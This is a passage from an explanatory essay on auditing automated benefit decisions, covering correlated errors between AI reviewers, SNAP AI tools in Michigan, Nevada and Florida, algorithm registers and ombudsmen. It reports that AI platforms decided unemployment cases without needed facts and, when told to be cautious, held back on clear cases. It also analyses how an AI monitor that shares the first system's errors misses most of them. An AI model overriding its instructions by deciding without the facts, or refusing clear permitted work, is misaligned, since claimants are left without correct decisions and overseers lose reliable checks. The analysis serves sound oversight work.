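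In both of the towns described earlier, ten systems are each wrong about 2 per cent of people. In the first town the errors are independent, and in the second all ten systems copy one register. If each agency audits 300 of its own decisions, it will find about six errors in either town, so its results will not show whether the errors are independent. If auditors instead follow 300 residents through all ten systems, they will find about 55 people with at least one error in the first town and about six people, each with ten errors, in the second.

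In Dunn's case, the auditors would start with her payslips and compare them with the tax record, the supplement, the debt and the housing file. They would see that three agencies had acted on one wrong figure, whereas an auditor at the housing office would see only an official debt. But checking ten decisions about each of 300 people would take 2,000 hours of staff time at 40 minutes per decision, although one set of payslips can be enough to check several decisions.

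Auditing the whole system also puts people's privacy at risk. The auditors would hold a file on each person that might combine wages, debts, illnesses and contact with child protection, which few officials could otherwise see together. A leak could do serious harm. Agencies might also want to use the linked files to look for fraud, and then people would have good reason to fear the audit.

A temporary sample of 300 people is much less intrusive than a permanent database of everyone. The law could require auditors to delete the links afterwards and forbid them to pass findings to investigators, even if some overpayments went uncollected as a result. Asking for consent would help too, but it could distort the result. Suppose 200 of the 300 people agree, of whom four have errors, and 100 refuse, of whom ten have errors. The auditors would report an error rate of 2 per cent, when the rate in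 the full sample was 4.7 per cent.

### A second machine as the reviewer

Software could check all 20,000 of the benefits agency's weekly flags, which its 50 reviewers cannot. If the first system has an error rate of e and the second misses a share m of those errors, a share e × m remains. With 300 errors in 10,000 cases, a second system that misses 8 per cent of them would leave 24, while one that misses 60 per cent would leave 180. (This assumes that every error the second system notices gets corrected.)

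A developer can estimate m from the second system's own error rate only if the two systems' errors are independent. In that case, a second system that is wrong 8 per cent of the time should miss about 8 per cent of the first system's errors. But language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often make the same mistakes, so this estimate may be too low.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

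The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost all would have got at least one if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those rejected by every employer may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that using different models doesn't guarantee that each employer will assess an applicant independently.

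Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. For two models that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, this gives

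m = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.6

The second model would therefore miss about 60 per cent of the first one's errors instead of 8 per cent.

An agency could look for a reviewer that makes different mistakes from the first system. In the same study, smaller open models were right about 66 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. The table applies these figures to 10,000 cases in which the first system makes 800 errors, and assumes that people settle every disagreement.

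| Second reviewer | Errors it misses (of 800) | Right results it disputes (of 9,200) | Cases for people to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 64 | 736 | 1,472 |
| Equally accurate, with correlated errors | 476 | 324 | 648 |
| Less accurate, with nearly independent errors | 362 | 3,038 | 3,476 |

The weaker model catches 114 more errors than the strong, correlated one, but people have to settle 2,828 more cases. Adding more automated reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues had five open models each judge answers in two ways, making ten reviewers, and calculated that together they provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. These correlations come from benchmark questions and may differ for benefit claims, so an agency would have to measure the correlations among its own reviewers.

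Shared errors also weaken the plan of sending only doubtful cases to a second reviewer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a fast, cheap model that grades text and reports how confident it is. When language models reviewed the errors Jev was most confident about, they gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to language models saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. The study counted disagreements with human graders as errors, but the graders may have followed conventions that nobody gave the models.

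If both systems rely on Dunn's faulty payroll file, the reviewer will miss the resulting error however well the systems reason, so m is 1 for that error. A vendor that tests its reviewer on random typing mistakes could accurately report a low m and still sell an agency a product that misses most of the errors that matter.

### Automated reviewers in benefit offices

American states are already buying such tools because of the new penalties for food-aid errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested systems. Michigan's tool reviews a case before a caseworker approves it. In March 2026, a state official told senators that the tool had completed 17,500 reviews in three months and found more than $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*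 (2026) reports that these errors came from about 1,500 of the reviews, which would average roughly $100 each.

These figures do not show whether the tool works, because a payment flagged as a potential error may be correct. Blake reports that the state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. Michigan says that its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. The tool targets payment errors, but USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* reports that 49.83 per cent of Michigan's 2024 refusals and terminations had some fault.

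Nevada has spent about $1 million on a tool that ranks cases by risk. Its vendor, SAS, says the tool helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. If that continued and every finding was right, the tool would pay for itself in about eight months. The state says nobody has wrongly lost benefits or waited longer because of the tool, but only a recheck of refused and delayed cases could confirm this.

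Florida's experience does not yet show whether AI raises or lowers error rates. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that the legislature's effort to reduce errors, which included $4 million for AI, had the opposite effect. But the error rates it cites run only to May 2026, and the state did not sign its AI contract until 11 September.

A more careful test used constructed unemployment insurance cases rather than live claims. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write the cases, some of which lacked a fact needed for a decision. In those cases the AI should have asked for more information, but four AI platforms did so only 15 per cent of the time on average and otherwise made a decision. Stronger instructions to be cautious made them hold back on clear cases too. Making the AI list the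 missing facts before deciding raised overall accuracy to 89 per cent.

That result suggests dividing the work between software and people. Software can check every file for missing information, and people can ring the employer or visit the claimant to get it. Such fact-finding is slow, and Afane and colleagues describe it as the main bottleneck in unemployment insurance. People also have to settle disagreements between systems and judge whether a claimant's excuse is reasonable. Most importantly, they have to check a random sample against evidence that neither system has used, because otherwise the agency cannot know m. Hossain and colleagues' methods need only about 100 trusted cases, but 100 cases contain few errors if the first system is accurate. At an error rate of 3 per cent, an agency would have to check about 3,300 random cases to find 100 errors on which to test the second system.

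### Registers and ombudsmen

Outsiders can check a system only if they know it exists. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, learned about the state's food-aid tool from the official's testimony in March 2026, when the tool was already in use. In July, the group requested records on how the tool works and its safeguards (ACLU of Michigan, 2026). Under Green's proposal, the state would have had to publish its evidence before launching the tool.

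A public register of algorithms would at least reveal that such tools exist, but agencies often fail to fill it in. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records in January 2025.

It is hard to tell how many systems a register leaves out. Suppose a register has 50 entries, and journalists use contracts and court cases to find 40 systems, ten of which are in the register. If the journalists' list is typical, the register covers about a quarter of all systems, so there are about 200. That estimate will be too high if journalists mostly find controversial systems that agencies prefer not to register. A register can also miss systems because of how it defines what must be listed. One limited to automated decisions might have omitted HMRC's Child Benefit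 suspensions, which HMRC did not count as automated.

Ombudsmen can demand documents that journalists never see, but they usually start investigating after people have complained. Australia's Ombudsman, for example, reported on the aged-care algorithm almost a year after its launch. If ombudsmen could also demand a random sample of cases from a new system in its first month, they would not have to wait for complaints.

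The federal recheck of SNAP cases shows that an outside body can do this routinely, but at considerable cost. If each of the roughly 25,000 rechecks took one working day, they would occupy about 100 full-time staff. A cheaper body could recheck 300 cases from each new system, but it would need its own access to payslips and other original evidence. Otherwise it would have to rely on officials' accounts, as Australia's Ombudsman did with Robodebt.
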